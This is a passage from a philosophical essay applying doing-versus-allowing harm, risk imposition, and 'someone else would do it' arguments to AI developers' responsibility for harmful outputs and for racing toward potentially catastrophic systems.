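Quinn thinks you kill this man, because you control the train and want it to keep going for the sake of the five. In a passage Woollard quotes in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Quinn says that "by deliberately not stopping it, you do have it continue". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn's view implies that you would not have killed him if you had left the cord alone for some unrelated reason and would not have minded someone else pulling it.

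A revenue-earning AI service resembles the train in that its developer can stop it at any time, keeps it running for the developer's own purposes, and would certainly object if someone else shut it down. The commercial purpose makes no difference, since Quinn counts the passenger as a killer even though the passenger's purpose is admirable.

The passenger wants the very movement that crushes the man, because the train cannot reach the five without passing over him. A developer, by contrast, earns its money from many millions of answers and could usually do without the few that wrong someone, so it can want the service to continue without wanting it to undress a particular stranger.

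Quinn's contrasting case suggests asking whether the developer would accept an outsider's offer to block only the harmful outputs, without affecting the rest of the service. A developer that would gladly accept is not, in Quinn's sense, having those outputs produced, but one that would refuse because the outputs attract users is in the passenger's position. Real filters also refuse some legitimate requests and may drive customers away. A developer that knows how to block a kind of violation, but leaves the filter off to avoid these effects, has decided to run the service with the violations in it. That seems close enough to the train case for Quinn's verdict to apply.

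Woollard agrees with Quinn that people can do harm through objects while doing nothing themselves, but rejects his explanation. A person might see a log rolling towards an enemy and let it roll because they want the enemy hurt, though they could easily stop it with a stone. They have both control and a harmful intention, yet only allow the injury. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when their car skids towards a pedestrian does harm if the car hits the pedestrian, even though they don't intend it to hit anyone. Woollard's explanation is that people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body, so the driver counts as doing what the car does.

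If Woollard is right, a developer cannot clear itself by showing that it never wanted the harmful outputs. When a chatbot falsely states that a stranger has a criminal record, nobody asked for the falsehood or profits from it, just as nobody wanted the skid. Whether the developer does the harm then depends on whether it is related to its AI system as a driver is to a car.

### Machines without drivers

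Constraints against doing harm protect people from other agents. Someone struck by lightning has suffered a misfortune, but nobody has infringed their rights. Driverless cars, the subject of Woollard's paper, are not quite like lightning or people, and philosophers disagree about which they resemble more. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves put autonomous machines nearer to natural disasters, because they think that acting for a reason requires consciousness. Christian List thinks that a machine, like a corporation, could have beliefs and make moral judgments without being conscious. The constraint applies directly to the machine's behavior if List is right, but if Talbot and colleagues are right, there may be no single correct answer yet to who acts through the machine.

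Woollard accepts that the answer may have to come partly from convention, but argues that any convention must protect people from machines as much as they are protected from human drivers. Suppose a driverless car is taking an injured passenger to the hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. A human driver would have to stop, and it would be absurd to let the car drive on because no human was steering. An AI developer therefore can't say that the system did the harm and that nobody wronged the victim.

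That still leaves the choice between the user and the developer. The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggests looking for the people who can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off. They supervise the machine much as a superior supervises a subordinate. With a hosted model, these people mostly work for the developer, which trains the model, writes its standing instructions, and can quickly change or stop it. The user steers a single conversation within limits the developer sets. So when a hosted model itself produces output that wrongs someone, there is a good case for counting the developer as doing harm, together with any user who asked for that output.

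Legislatures and courts are now working out their own conventions. The European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in December 2026, as Vergnolle reports, and Asato's lawsuit may help settle what British privacy law requires. Woollard argues that once such a practice exists, the moral constraint applies, as it already does to ordinary cars. But a legal ruling can assign liability without settling who did the harm. For example, employers often pay for accidents that their drivers cause, even though the employers weren't driving.

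Woollard's account also applies to harms that a system merely allows. It holds that people may often refuse to prevent harm because their bodies would not really belong to them if others could always call on them for help. This reason does not apply to a driverless car with no passengers. Woollard discusses a case from Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd and an empty car could save the crowd only by hitting the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding. Woollard leaves open whether hitting the motorcyclist would be permissible, but replies that if it were, requiring the car to do so need not demand too much of anybody. The programmers have to make the car respond in some way, and programming it to act is not in principle more work than programming it not to.

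The same reasoning applies to the Raines' second accusation. Requiring a chatbot to end a dangerous conversation, or to put a user in touch with help, doesn't commandeer anyone's body, so a developer can't rely on the permission a human stranger might have to walk away. The developer could still object that detecting a crisis is difficult, or that reporting private conversations would wrong users who were in no danger. These are good reasons to design the response carefully, but they don't show that the developer may do nothing. Even if a system only allowed a user's death, the developer may have wronged the user by building it that way.

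### The poisoned teapot and the finger spasm

Some harms come from what a system has already done. Suppose a chatbot told several hundred users last week that two drugs were safe to take together, and the developer has just discovered that they are not. Correcting the model protects future users but doesn't help those who still believe the wrong answer.

Jason Hanna devised a case with this structure. An agent poisoned a teapot this morning, and the victim, who drinks from it every afternoon, will die unless the agent warns them now. By keeping quiet, the agent would let the earlier poisoning become a killing, without poisoning anyone again. Hanna calls this *letting oneself do harm*.

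Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change* (2021), uses two variations to show why the case is puzzling. In the first, the agent can either warn the victim or save two strangers from drowning. Intuitively, the agent should warn the victim, although someone who had nothing to do with the poison should save the two strangers. This suggests that letting oneself do harm is worse than merely letting people die. In the second, two people will drink from the teapot, and the agent can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. Intuitively, the agent must not do that. This suggests that letting oneself do harm is not as bad as killing, because if it were, killing the stranger would be a lesser wrong than letting the two drink.

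Ingmar Persson doubts that anything could justify this middle position. He imagines an agent holding a gun who feels a spasm beginning in one finger. Unless the agent suppresses it, the finger will pull the trigger and kill someone. Persson denies that it can matter morally whether the cause of death is inside the agent's body or outside it. He also suspects that people who give priority to saving their own victims are guilty of "repulsive moral self-indulgence", because they care more about not killing anyone themselves than about how many people die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna argues that explanations of why letting oneself do harm is worse than letting die tend to imply that it is as bad as killing, while explanations of why it is less bad than killing tend to imply that it is no worse than letting die.

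Unruh solves this by classifying letting oneself do harm as a special way of allowing it. People have special obligations to those they have wronged and those they can foresee wronging. These obligations require the agent to warn the victim before helping strangers, but don't permit the agent to kill someone else to fulfill them. This also offers a reply to Persson's charge of self-indulgence, since the agent hurries back because of what they owe the victim, not to keep their own moral record clean.

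The agent seems to have this obligation even when they were not at fault. If someone else had mislabeled the jar and the agent had put arsenic in the tea thinking it was sugar, the agent should still go back as soon as they found out. A developer that tested its model carefully before release would still have to warn the users who received the dangerous advice. Unruh admits that deontologists need to say more about why an agent's own involvement should count for as much as these intuitions suggest. Unruh also leaves the spasm case unresolved, noting that deontologists could deny that an involuntary movement is something a person does, or insist that people have a special responsibility for what their bodies do.

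Unruh argues that such cases are common. When a long time passes between an action and the harm it causes, the agent usually has chances to intervene. Countries that emitted carbon dioxide decades ago can still limit the damage, and if they don't, they let themselves do harm. Companies and governments can be in this position because they remain the same agent while their staff change. In one of Unruh's examples, a city council bought cheap, faulty railway switchboards years ago and now fails to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could have urged it to act, but had no part in the purchase, merely allows harm. An AI developer that receives reports of faults in a model it released last year is in the same position as the council.

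### Hosted models and published weights

A developer that hosts its model can correct or withdraw it, which in one respect makes its position worse than the poisoner's. The poisoner need do nothing more once the poison is in the pot, but a hosted model can wrong someone next week only if the developer keeps running it. Next week's violations will therefore be new harms rather than late effects of an old one. The teapot is a better analogy for the lasting effects of earlier outputs, such as last week's drug advice or the images of Asato that she wants deleted.

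Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't recall those copies, doesn't supply the computing power and doesn't see the requests, and other people may have removed the safeguards. When someone uses such a copy to make a fake nude image of a stranger, the developer's contribution is more like the paint shop's. The examples of Quinn's train and Woollard's car don't show that the developer does the harm, because both depend on a connection to the machine that the developer has given up.

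But the developer chose to give up that connection, so the moral question becomes whether it should have published the weights. Unruh describes an agent who can press a button now that will make a later decision irreversible. If people ought to undo their wrong decisions when they can, it seems they also ought not to destroy their ability to do so. Publishing weights permanently destroys that ability. There can be good reasons to publish, such as letting users keep their copies if the company halts. Still, because a developer can't correct the mistake after publishing, it needs to be more confident beforehand that the model will not wrong people.

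The table in the running case assumes that the developer hosts all its systems, since halting reduces violations from 1,000 to zero. If 200 of the 1,000 involved published copies instead, halting would prevent only 800. The developer could not be obliged to recall copies it has no way to recall, but it could still warn people about known faults and help victims get images removed. If it had been wrong to publish the model, it would owe these efforts to its own victims before it helped strangers.

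There are also limits on what the developer may do to reduce the damage. It might find a way to break into users' computers and delete the copies, but if some of those copies were keeping people safe, deleting them would harm those people. The developer may not do this, just as the poisoner may not run over a stranger even to save two victims. The same restriction applies to building a more powerful system to protect people from the earlier ones, if building it would itself wrong someone.

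## Is it a wrong to expose people to a risk of catastrophe?

Suppose the developer in the running case races and nothing goes wrong, which is likely, since its own systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe. If the developer still wronged people by exposing them to that risk, racing breaks a constraint however it turns out. If only an actual catastrophe would have wronged them, the developer can't find out whether it is doing wrong until it is too late to stop.

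### Near misses

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a case in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth behaved badly, but philosophers disagree about whether she did anything to Adam.

The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argues that exposing people to a risk harms them, because a good chance of staying unhurt is part of being well off. John Oberdiek describes the loss as one of autonomy, because someone who imposes a risk takes away safe options. For a few seconds, Adam no longer had a safe sidewalk to walk on. The problem for both views is that Adam's evening went exactly as it would have if Beth had taken a taxi. He was not hurt or frightened, and he didn't change his route.

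Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and reported that ignition was very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so the test never lowered anyone's real chance of survival or closed off a safe option. If going ahead wronged people, it did so because of what the physicists knew and didn't know at the time.

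Another view is that people have a right against having risks imposed on them. Judith Jarvis Thomson explored it in the essay "Imposing Risks", and David McCarthy later defended it. An act can infringe such a right without causing any hidden injury. Someone who secretly reads your diary and puts it back infringes your right to privacy even if your life goes on unchanged. In the same way, Beth infringed Adam's right, and because she had no justification, she also violated it. But a right against every risk would be very broad, since even a careful driver endangers each pedestrian slightly. Its defenders can say that careful drivers infringe the right with good justification, or they can limit the right to serious risks. Either way, they still need a method for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

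On a third view, only the harm that results can wrong anyone. Beth was reckless and the police should have stopped her, but Adam has no complaint. This fits the law of compensation, since Adam can't sue over an injury he never had. But it gives Beth little help in deciding whether to drive, because she must decide before anyone knows how the trip will end. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, argues that a requirement of harm to others can't separate good risks from bad ones among acts that might hurt somebody. The view does even worse with a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the developer wrongs nobody until the catastrophe happens, when no one is left to object. A right against serious and unjustified risks avoids this problem, because people can invoke it before the catastrophe.

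### How likely must the harm be?

A constraint against killing also needs a rule for acts that only might kill. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes building absolute constraints into AI systems, and points out that the two simplest rules fail. A rule against only those acts that are certain to kill would allow someone to play Russian roulette on a stranger, while a rule against any chance of killing would forbid driving to the supermarket. Treating a killing as infinitely bad does not help either. A millionth of infinity is still infinite, so driving carefully would be as bad as driving drunk.

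Many deontologists therefore set a probability threshold. An act is wrong if its chance of breaking the constraint is above the threshold, and otherwise the constraint doesn't apply. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, notes that this seems arbitrary, because it is hard to believe that an act with a 28 percent chance of breaking a promise could be strictly forbidden when one with a 27 percent chance is fine.

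Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle of rational choice. Suppose you have tickets to a game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose also that keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that you promised is at least one half, then for any level of outcome, painting is at least as likely as the game to turn out that well or better, and for some levels it is more likely. You then have no good reason to choose the game. If the chance is below one half, the argument no longer works, because the game is more likely to turn out at least as well as going to the game without breaking a promise.

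A limit of one half wouldn't rule out racing, or even a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. Tarsney presents it only as a minimum requirement, so deontologists can be more cautious. Tarsney adds that the limit can fall close to zero for agents who are also unsure how good or bad their options are in other respects.

### Two skiers

Thresholds cause a different problem when risks combine. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting the skier. If the skier means to kill them, you may shoot to defend the ten. If the skier is unaware of the danger, shooting would kill an innocent person, which an absolutist theory forbids.

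Now add a second skier, who threatens ten other people on another slope. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and each skier has an 8 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is below the threshold, so you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.1536,

or about 15 percent, so the threshold forbids shooting both. You seem to be allowed to do each of two things and forbidden to do the pair. Jackson and Smith add that a very good shot might hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be absurd if using two bullets made the killings permissible.

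Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the paradox disappears if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier's objection becomes stronger because you also shoot at the other. Each can object only to their own 8 percent chance of being killed while innocent, so nobody can object to the combined 15 percent risk. The number of bullets you use also makes no difference.

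This works well for the skiers, but it has an awkward consequence for a developer. Racing exposes each person to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe that the developer causes. A product certain to kill 8 million people, chosen at random from the world's population, would expose each person to the same chance. An individual threshold high enough to permit racing would therefore permit the product too. Almost nobody would accept that, so a defender of individual thresholds must either set them well below 1 in 1,000 or admit that the number of people at risk also matters.

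Tarsney uses a similar step to argue against absolutism, the view that no stakes can justify breaking certain constraints. Suppose you may take a 1 percent risk of killing one innocent person in order to save ten. Then it seems you may do so 1,000 times, for different people, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die. If so, it is hard to see why you couldn't press a single button that has all these effects at once, or why it should matter if the button were certain to kill exactly ten people and save 10,000. An absolutist who agrees has accepted killing people for certain. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's least bad reply is to insist that 1,000 choices differ from one, even when a single movement carries them out. Most deontologists are not absolutists and could simply accept the conclusion. But that wouldn't do much to help them justify racing, because Tarsney's button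 saves a thousand people for each one it kills, while racing prevents two expected deaths for each one it causes.

### Small chances of enormous harms

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves out how bad the harm would be. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) compares an ordinary car with one whose battery powers the safety system of the world's nuclear weapons. The two cars are equally likely to hit someone on the way to work. A crash in the ordinary car would kill one person, but a crash in the other would launch the warheads and make Earth uninhabitable. If the chance of a crash is below the threshold, the driver may ignore it in both cases and has no moral reason to prefer the ordinary car. An AI developer that reasoned this way would treat a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone like a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing one user.

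Thresholds also let people ignore a risk by dividing it into parts that each fall below the threshold. Barrington imagines two military commanders who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray, and the threshold is 0.3 percent. If the first commander's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he may not fire. The second commander's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each building has only a 0.2 percent chance of being hit, so the second commander may ignore both risks and fire. A developer with a threshold of 1 in 1,500 could likewise ignore its 1 in 1,000 risk by treating it as a 1 in 2,000 risk of a cyberattack and a 1 in 2,000 risk of an engineered disease. The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total risk of harm from an act.

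Risks that accumulate from one act to the next are harder to deal with. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the *Faust parameter*, the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up across all companies' releases. With a 2 percent risk each time, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At the running case's risk of 1 in 1,000 per system, ten new systems would carry a total risk of about 1 percent.

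Barrington suggests that an agent who has already taken some risk should face a stricter limit next time. But Tarsney finds it implausible that one agent may take a risk that another may not, just because the second has used up more of a lifetime allowance of risk. That objection is persuasive when the risks are to different strangers, but much weaker when a company exposes the same 8 billion people again and again, since each of them can object to the whole series.

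### Scaling the constraint

The alternative is to make a constraint more or less stringent depending on the probability of harm. A 1 percent chance of killing someone would then count one hundredth as much as killing them for certain, and a chance of killing two people would count twice as much as the same chance of killing one. Lazar (2017) gives this approach some support by arguing that a killing is a worse wrong the more likely the death was when the agent acted.

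Barrington combines scaling with a limit. Agents first rule out any act whose expected wrongdoing is too great, then choose whichever remaining act has the best results. An example limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. If the seriousness of killing increases in proportion to the number of victims, the equivalent limit for killing 8 billion people is 1 in 80 trillion. Racing exceeds that limit by a factor of 80 billion. This approach accounts for severity, but it is so strict that it threatens to rule out ordinary activities too. For example, no airline could be sure that the chance of its flights helping to spread a disease that kills billions is below 1 in 80 trillion.

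A constraint could instead be a weight without a fixed limit. Let *k* be the number of deaths an agent must prevent to justify causing one. Racing causes 8 million expected deaths through the developer's own systems and prevents 16 million through its rivals', so it is justified only if

16 million > *k* × 8 million,

which means that *k* must be less than 2. Few deontologists would set it so low. Most think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, which puts *k* above 5 in that case. If *k* were above 10, racing would be wrong even if it eliminated the rivals' risk completely.

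The drawback of scaling is that once a killing has a finite weight, enough trivial benefits can outweigh it. Tarsney complains that such a theory gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Some philosophers have tried to prevent this by capping the total value of benefits so that they can never justify a killing, but Barrington shows that caps have odd effects too. Suppose the total value of saving lives can never exceed five times the value of saving one. A charity's president will save 5 million people by going to work, and could save one more by spending an extra dollar on the trip. Because the total is already so close to the cap, the extra life counts for less than the dollar. Caps give the worst results when very many lives are at stake, as they are for an AI developer.

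Scaling still seems better than a bare threshold for risks of this size. It explains why the nuclear car is worse than the ordinary one, and a deontologist who uses it can keep *k* high. But the calculation treats racing as if it killed some people to save others, although the same 8 billion people face both risks. This overlap may weaken the constraint.

### Why not stay at home?

A debate about much smaller decisions shows how the constraint might weaken. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, start from the long-run effects of everyday acts. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers. Some get home at different times and so conceive different children, which changes who lives in every later generation. Over centuries, your trip will almost certainly lead to some early deaths and prevent others, and you have no reason to expect more of one than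 of the other.

A consequentialist can ignore these effects because they cancel out, but a deontologist apparently can't, because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If you drive, you do the harms that follow, whereas if you stay at home, you merely allow the harms that driving would have prevented. This reasoning implies that you should stay at home, and that you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a highly demanding duty to benefit people in the far future.

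Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, finds that some easier replies fail. One is that nobody can foresee these harms. But it would be wrong to pour an unknown chemical into a well if you knew it would turn poisonous one day, even if you couldn't tell when or whom it would hurt. Another is that people are allowed to impose small risks in the course of ordinary life. But a trip is almost certain to lead to someone's death eventually, so the risk is not small.

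Unruh's own answer depends on a case in which a rock is lying on the rail of a motorway bridge and will probably fall on the traffic soon. Ann replaces it with an identical rock, which is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If it kills a driver, Ann has done that harm. But every driver was already in as much danger before, so she has treated them very differently from someone who puts a rock on an empty rail. Driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock, because for any future person it is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it. Unruh concludes that the constraint applies when an act raises someone's *ex ante* risk, meaning their risk as judged beforehand. When it doesn't, the reason against doing harm is too weak to require anyone to stay at home.

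Unruh developed this argument further in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it with the condition reversed, so that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act does *not* increase anyone's risk. The constraint would then still apply to trips to the supermarket but not to ordinary murders.

### Complaints before and after the event

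Contractualists also distinguish between judging a risk beforehand and judging it afterwards. They hold that people should act in ways they could justify to each person affected, and they compare the complaints different individuals would have. Suppose a bridge is to be built, and construction work sometimes kills people. Before the work starts, each worker can complain only of a small risk, which the bridge may justify. Afterwards, the family of a worker who fell can complain of a death, which shorter journeys for travelers hardly seem to justify. The first complaint is called *ex ante* and the second *ex post*. The philosopher Johann Frick has defended deciding by ex ante complaints, while Suikkanen (2019) tries to combine the two approaches in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*.

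Unruh uses ex ante risks to determine what people may do, and ex post harms to determine whom they must compensate. This division is sensible for bridges, but human extinction would leave no one to pay or receive compensation. A developer that endangers everyone therefore can't plan to make amends later, and has to answer any objections before it acts.

The choice of perspective usually makes a large difference. If a company sold the product that kills 8 million people at random, each person's complaint beforehand would be discounted by their 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, but the company would know for certain that 8 million people would have the full complaint afterwards. But if a catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, the chance that any particular person dies is the same as the chance that somebody does. Both are 1 in 1,000, so discounting a complaint by either gives the same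 answer.

The shared danger also protects the ex ante view from an objection. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post that draws on a paper by Kowalczyk, describes three people hidden in suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a bridge above it. Pushing the top suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside and save the other two. Nobody knows who is where, so pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, and the ex ante view supports it. But suppose the suitcase takes an hour to push, and after half an hour you can see who is in it. That person now has a decisive complaint, so you should stop. You could have predicted this from the start, and the half hour of pushing achieved nothing except frightening someone.

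In that story, new information sets one person's interests against the other two's. In the running case, the catastrophe would kill either all members of the public or none, so their interests don't conflict over it. If the developer discovered halfway through training that its system was far more dangerous than expected, everyone's risk would go up, and everyone would have the same reason to want the developer to stop.

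### Asking the passengers

Häggström asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, and finds that the differences mostly make Altman's position worse. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, 8 billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people at risk first.

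Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 offered far greater benefits than five saved minutes. But he thinks even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is hard to justify, since it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not claim that such a risk is always wrong, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms can lead to absurd results. He judges the actual risk to be well into double-digit percentages, and says developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything.

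It isn't clear what it would mean to get consent from 8 billion people first. Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but if everyone affected by a large engineering project could veto it, almost no such project could go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. This would address the complaint that a few executives are deciding for everyone, but it wouldn't fully address the objection of someone who voted against the risk and still has to bear it.

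Unlike the people in the running case, the taxi's passengers can wait safely. Suppose a truck is speeding towards the taxi from behind, and waiting carries a 2 percent risk of death. Most passengers would then want the driver to jump. The developer could say it is in this position, because people face a slightly greater total risk if it doesn't race. But if there is time, the driver should still ask the passengers, and those who could see the road might disagree about the truck. The public has even more reason to check the developer's figures, because the developer profits from racing and racing reduces the total risk by only 1 in 1,000.

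### Do the rivals belong in the baseline?

Whether racing raises anyone's ex ante risk depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes what rivals will do, racing lowers each person's risk from 10 to 9 in 1,000, and nobody has an ex ante complaint. If it includes only the developer's own actions, racing raises each person's risk from zero to 1 in 1,000, and all 8 billion people have an ex ante complaint.

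Two cases suggest opposite answers. In a case from Unruh, an officer orders vaccinations during an outbreak, knowing that some vials are contaminated and will give people the disease. There is no time to test them. The order seems permissible, although some people will fall ill who would have stayed healthy. MacAskill and Mogensen use a version of a case from Kamm, in which a town can buy an ambulance whose onboard AI disables the brakes whenever running someone over would get a larger number of patients to the hospital alive. Buying the ambulance seems wrong, even though it would lower every resident's risk of death.

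Unruh explains the difference by saying that the constraint applies to particular harms, not to a person's overall prospects. A company may not sell something that causes one kind of cancer just because it prevents another kind equally often. The ambulance increases people's risk of being run over, and makes up for this by improving their chance of surviving other emergencies, not by reducing the number of accidents. If the town bought an ordinary ambulance and also trained its drivers, so that ambulances hit no more people than before, it would not violate the constraint.

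By this standard racing looks more like the vaccine, because it reduces the risk of the same kind of event that it might cause. Dying in an AI catastrophe is equally bad for the victim whichever company built the system, so the baseline includes the risk from rivals. But a critic can describe the harm more narrowly, as being killed by this developer. The baseline then excludes rivals, and racing raises the risk. Deontologists often care about this narrower harm, since a constraint limits what each agent may do to people.

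If we leave the rivals out, the developer can't appeal to the permission that people have to impose small risks in everyday life. Unruh bases that permission on what people would lose under a ban. People who could never use a stove or drive a car would lose control of their own bodies and belongings, whereas someone who enjoys dropping stones from a balcony can be expected to give it up. A company barred from training its next model can still run its current ones and do most other things. The risk is also not small, since it amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Racing would then wrong everyone it endangered, even if the catastrophe never happened, unless some further justification outweighed their claims.

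If the rivals are included, the reason against racing is much weaker, and reducing everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 may outweigh it. The developer would be in much the same position as the officer with the vaccine. But the officer can treat the outbreak as fixed because a virus, unlike a rival developer, can't choose to stop.

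## Does it matter that others would build dangerous AI anyway?

A developer that races to protect people from its rivals is relying on a prediction about what those rivals will do. The best case for racing is that a careful company at the front keeps careless ones from setting the pace. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, explains how this could work. A company can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring during training, or by delaying whenever something looks risky. Both are expensive, so it needs some market power and a lead over its pursuers to afford them. If the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would take bigger risks. (Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says that the views in it are independent.)

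The argument "if we don't build it, someone else will" can mean two different things. The *no-difference claim* is that the developer's choice doesn't matter, because a rival would soon build an equally dangerous system. The *prevention claim* is that the choice matters a great deal, because the rival's system would be worse.

In the running case, the no-difference claim would be true if racing reduced the risk from rivals by exactly as much as it added. In the table, racing reduces that risk by twice as much as it adds, so the prevention claim is true by stipulation. An executive can't make both claims about the same system, because a choice that makes no difference doesn't prevent anything.

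### A substitute waiting in line

Suppose that Franz, a prison guard, has orders to shoot a man he knows to be innocent. If Franz refuses, his colleague Hans will shoot the man at the same time and in the same way. Franz still can't defend killing the man by saying that Hans would have done it anyway. He would wrong the prisoner, even though the prisoner would be no worse off than if Franz had refused.

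The fact that someone else would have done the same also makes no difference to whether an act counts as killing or letting die. Suppose an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor, while a second assassin, Baxter, waits with a rifle in case Sassan loses his nerve. Taken literally, Persson and Savulescu's test implies that Sassan only let Victor die, since Baxter would have shot him even if Sassan had made no decision. That is plainly wrong, and to avoid it a defender of the test would have to ask whether this particular death, from this bullet, would still have happened. Sassan killed Victor because he started the process that actually caused the death. If Sassan had lowered his rifle and Baxter had fired, Baxter would be the killer, and Sassan would at most have failed to stop him.

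The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. They later have doubts about this, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers' bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit's act counts as a share of the harm, even when the share is too small to notice. The same reply works against a company that says it speeds up AI development too little to matter.

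Dividing the harm among those who contribute to it does not answer someone who really would be replaced, because all of the harm would happen without them. Glover, who gave great weight to consequences, accepted that "someone else would do it anyway" could sometimes succeed as an excuse, but thought people use it too readily because they overlook side effects, such as the chance that their example will encourage others. He also discussed a stricter principle from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him.

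Side effects matter especially in AI development because companies watch one another so closely. The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes every company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Any company that gives in to this pressure adds to it, since its rivals can then cite that company as a reason to hurry. Unlike Hans, who would shoot whatever Franz did, a rival developer might be racing partly because this one is.

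A developer can't justify racing by claiming that others would build dangerous AI anyway. Even if the claim were true, the developer would be the one endangering people, and racing would make nobody safer.

### George's job

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that tests the prevention claim in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has poor health and small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George turns it down, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

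Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with everyone's welfare, will tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams objected above all to how they reach this answer. They treat George's research and the other chemist's as interchangeable, so only the total matters. This leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what they do, as opposed to what they fail to stop others from doing. Williams also argued that it is unreasonable to expect George to set aside the convictions he has built his life around whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

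This last argument applies better to an AI company's employees than to the company itself, which has no life to build in that sense. The point about responsibility applies to both, because a company, like a person, can be the one that does a thing.

George has a better case for taking the job than a developer has for racing, because he would make the world safer by working slowly. A developer that worked slowly would lose its lead, so it has to pursue the dangerous research at least as zealously as the people it hopes to displace. Its position is closer to that of a George who promises to invent the weapons first and store them more securely. The developer can claim only that it would build the same kind of thing more carefully.

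### One violation to prevent two

Racing adds 8 million expected deaths from the developer's own systems and removes 16 million from its rivals'. If causing a catastrophe would violate people's rights, a developer that races risks a violation to prevent a greater risk of the same kind of violation. Deontologists usually forbid such trades, and critics have long found this puzzling.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights limit what each of us may do, even when violating one person's rights would prevent more violations. He considered a mob that is killing people and burning houses, and that someone could calm by punishing an innocent person for the crime that enraged it. If we aim only to minimize rights violations, it seems that we should punish the innocent person. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected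 it because people are separate. When we sacrifice one person for others, no larger being bears the loss and also enjoys the gain.

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed the puzzle further in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He asked why, if violating someone's rights is so objectionable, it is rational to forbid an act that would lead to fewer violations overall. Philosophers now call this the *paradox of deontology*.

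One reply, which Kamm and Thomas Nagel developed, appeals to people's moral status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent two killings, everyone would be the sort of being whom others may kill for that purpose. If it is impermissible, everyone is inviolable and so has a higher status. This includes the two who die, because their killers wrong them more gravely. The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected that people whom others must rescue, even by killing someone, also have a kind of status, which he called being unignorable. Defenders of the reply then have to explain why it is better to be inviolable than unignorable.

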